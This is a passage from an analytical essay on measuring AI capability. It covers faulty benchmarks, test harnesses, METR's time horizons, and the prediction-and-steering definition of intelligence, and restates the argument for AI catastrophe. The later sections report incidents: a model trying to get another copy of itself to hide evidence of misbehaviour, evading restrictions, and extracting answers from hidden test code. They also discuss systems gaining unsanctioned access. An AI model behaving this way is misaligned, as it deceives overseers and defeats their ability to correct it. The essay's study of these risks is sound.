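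That makes at least 82 faulty problems out of 500. If their tests rejected every correct repair, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers could score no more than about 84 per cent, while a model that had memorised them could score higher. A better score near the top of the scale could therefore be a sign of cheating or memorisation. The auditors discovered this without a theory of intelligence, by reading the problems and checking whether the tests were fair. It is much harder to check a claim about general intelligence this way.

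A model's score also depends on the *harness*, the software that passes information between the test and the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, and people can solve all of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness. On the same day it scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model as it plays.

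Both scores are genuine, but the difference between them doesn't represent progress. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair comparison between companies because every model gets the same harness. A customer who will use OpenAI's features anyway may care more about the higher one. Both scores measure the model together with a harness, because a model can't play without one. Despite the test's name, ARC Prize did not claim that either result showed Astra was AGI.

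### A time horizon is a construct too

Nguyen and Fithian show that METR's measure contains more theory than a plain record of tasks would. METR's formula assumes that the relation between human time and difficulty for AI is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and allowed the line to bend. Their curve predicted results on held-back tasks better than a version of METR's formula did.

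Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any more difficult for AI. A model whose time horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose time horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows the same tenfold increase for both.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After they adjusted the scale, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's figures, more closely than their own improved time horizons did. They suggest that METR may have been measuring a general ability at software tasks and expressing it in hours. The defender's reply is therefore true of the raw results, which record whether a system passed each task. It is not quite true of the headline figure, a property that METR infers from many results, just as a psychologist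 infers an ability from test answers.

That doesn't discredit the figure. METR publishes its data, which let two statisticians find the bend in the curve. But a time horizon is only meaningful where human time predicts how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relation between the two for tasks that involve understanding video. Ord points out that some spatial problems are easy for people but hard for AI, and that AI can quickly do some jobs that would take people a very long time.

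METR's tasks also have clear goals that a program can check. METR reports that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. It expects horizons in different fields to vary by several orders of magnitude. A system with a 16-hour horizon in software could therefore have a horizon of a few minutes in another field.

### Intelligence as prediction and steering

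The most alarming arguments about AI go far beyond any test result. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Critics say such arguments depend on the word "intelligence". Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* criticizes unexamined premises and a linguistic trick. A blog post from Pebblebed, an investment firm, objects that "intelligence" is "not a technical term" and can't support such arguments.

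Adam Becker, a science journalist, made a more specific objection in his September 2025 Atlantic review of the book. He wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares treat intelligence as one measurable thing that grows with computing power, whereas a person can be brilliant at one task and hopeless at another.

Yudkowsky and Soares do define intelligence in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book. They compare it to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but both turn other forms of energy into motion. Likewise, they call anything intelligent if it does the work of *prediction* (anticipating what will happen) and *steering* (bringing about a chosen result). They say they don't object to other definitions in other contexts, because "words are just words".

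Prediction, they argue, has an objective score, the logarithm of the probability that someone gave to what actually happened. Suppose that the sky is blue on 80 per cent of days. A forecaster who says "80 per cent blue, 20 per cent grey" every day scores on average:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

If she exaggerates and says 99 per cent blue, her average falls to −0.93, because she loses many points on the grey days. She scores best by saying what she thinks. Two good forecasters with the same information will tend to agree, since both are trying to predict the same sky.

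Steering has no such common answer, since two equally skilled generals may want opposite outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that more training will make an AI system's predictions more accurate almost automatically, but will not automatically make it aim at what people want. This inference is central to their case, and renaming prediction and steering would make it no stronger or weaker.

Their definition meets Pebblebed's objection better than Becker's. It doesn't refer to race, schooling or human averages, and it isn't meaningless. A reader commenting on *The Futility of Intelligence* compared "intelligent" to "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast rules out a head start as the reason, even though it doesn't explain how the cheetah's muscles made it fast.

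But Becker was asking whether skill in one area brings skill in others, and the supplement's examples suggest that it need not. The stock market predicts share prices better than almost anyone, and the chess program Stockfish steers a chessboard better than any person, but neither can do the other's task. The logarithm gives each forecast an objective score, but someone still has to choose which forecasts to include, and a meteorologist and a political analyst could each beat the other on her own subject. Yudkowsky and Soares need evidence that AI systems will become good at predicting and steering in all areas, which a definition can't provide.

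### Power instead of intelligence

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that the debate should be about power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. People today can alter the climate, though their brains are much the same as those of people who lived before farming. The difference comes from knowledge, tools and institutions, so high intelligence alone was never enough to give anyone power over the world.

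They conclude that people should worry less about how capable an AI system is and more about what it is allowed to do. A company can limit a system's access to money, accounts and machinery, monitor what it does, and build in ways to shut it down. *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, a Vox article, compares their view and that of Yudkowsky and Soares to the drawing that can be seen as either a rabbit or a duck. Parts of the disagreement are a matter of temperament, as the comparison suggests, but people can test whether access controls hold.

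Their distinction between skill and power is useful. A chess program can be far better than its owner at chess and have no power over her, while a mediocre trading program with access to a billion dollars has a good deal of power. Tests like METR's measure skill but not power, so a regulator would also need a list of what each system can access.

The weak point is that a system can use its capabilities to gain power. One that is good at finding holes in software may be able to give itself access that nobody granted. METR reports that OpenAI shared incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour, and that the model tried more often to deceive people or get round restrictions. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed, but warned that if a later model seemed to misbehave less often, it might have learned not to get caught. Companies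 may also hand over power willingly, because an assistant is worth more to them if it can spend money and change files.

### The argument restated

We can now write out the argument for catastrophe without the word "intelligence" and see what each step requires:

| Usual wording | In terms of capability and power | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI will become more intelligent than people | Systems will outperform people at hacking, research, persuasion and planning | Results for each kind of task |
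| It will make itself more intelligent | Systems will speed up AI research, and the gains will continue and spread to other tasks | Measured speed-ups, and a reason to expect them to continue and spread |
| It will have its own goals | Systems will pursue results that their developers did not want | Their behaviour in tests and in use |
| It will overpower humanity | Systems will gain so much access or influence that people can't stop them | Tests of permissions and defences |

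The first step still works without the concept of intelligence, but it becomes several claims, which may be true at different times. AI progress in software is some evidence of progress in hacking, but little evidence of progress in persuasion.

The third step depends least on the concept of intelligence. A chess program can win whether or not its opponent considers it intelligent, and a model doesn't need to be intelligent in any grand sense to do something its developers forbade. Sol did so when it extracted the expected answer from hidden code. This is a small example, since METR's instructions may have encouraged some of the cheating, and a program that cheats on a test is very far from one that would kill people. But Yudkowsky and Soares's distinction leads us to expect this kind of failure, in which a system becomes more skilled without its goals moving closer to what people want.

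Restating the argument without the word "intelligent" weakens its second step the most. "More intelligent" makes it sound as if a single quantity increases itself. Without that word, Good's feedback loop covers only the design of AI, and we need separate evidence that the improvement spreads to other tasks.

The trend in time horizons can't fill the gap. If the horizon doubles every four months from 16 hours, it will reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in a little over two years. At the older rate of seven months, it would take about four years. These are serious possibilities for software. But METR acknowledges that growth that later levels off looks exponential at first, so the data can't show where growth will stop. Nguyen and Fithian add that the current relation between the time a task takes humans and its difficulty may not hold for much longer tasks.

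Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly answer that they need only enough improvement, in enough areas, for a system to defeat the people trying to contain it, not improvement without limit. This weaker claim still requires evidence about the spread of abilities and about human defences, and the fourth step depends on the same evidence.

Many lesser dangers do not depend on the second or third step. A system that could break into hospital computers would be dangerous even if it could do nothing else, never improved, and relied on a criminal to choose the target.
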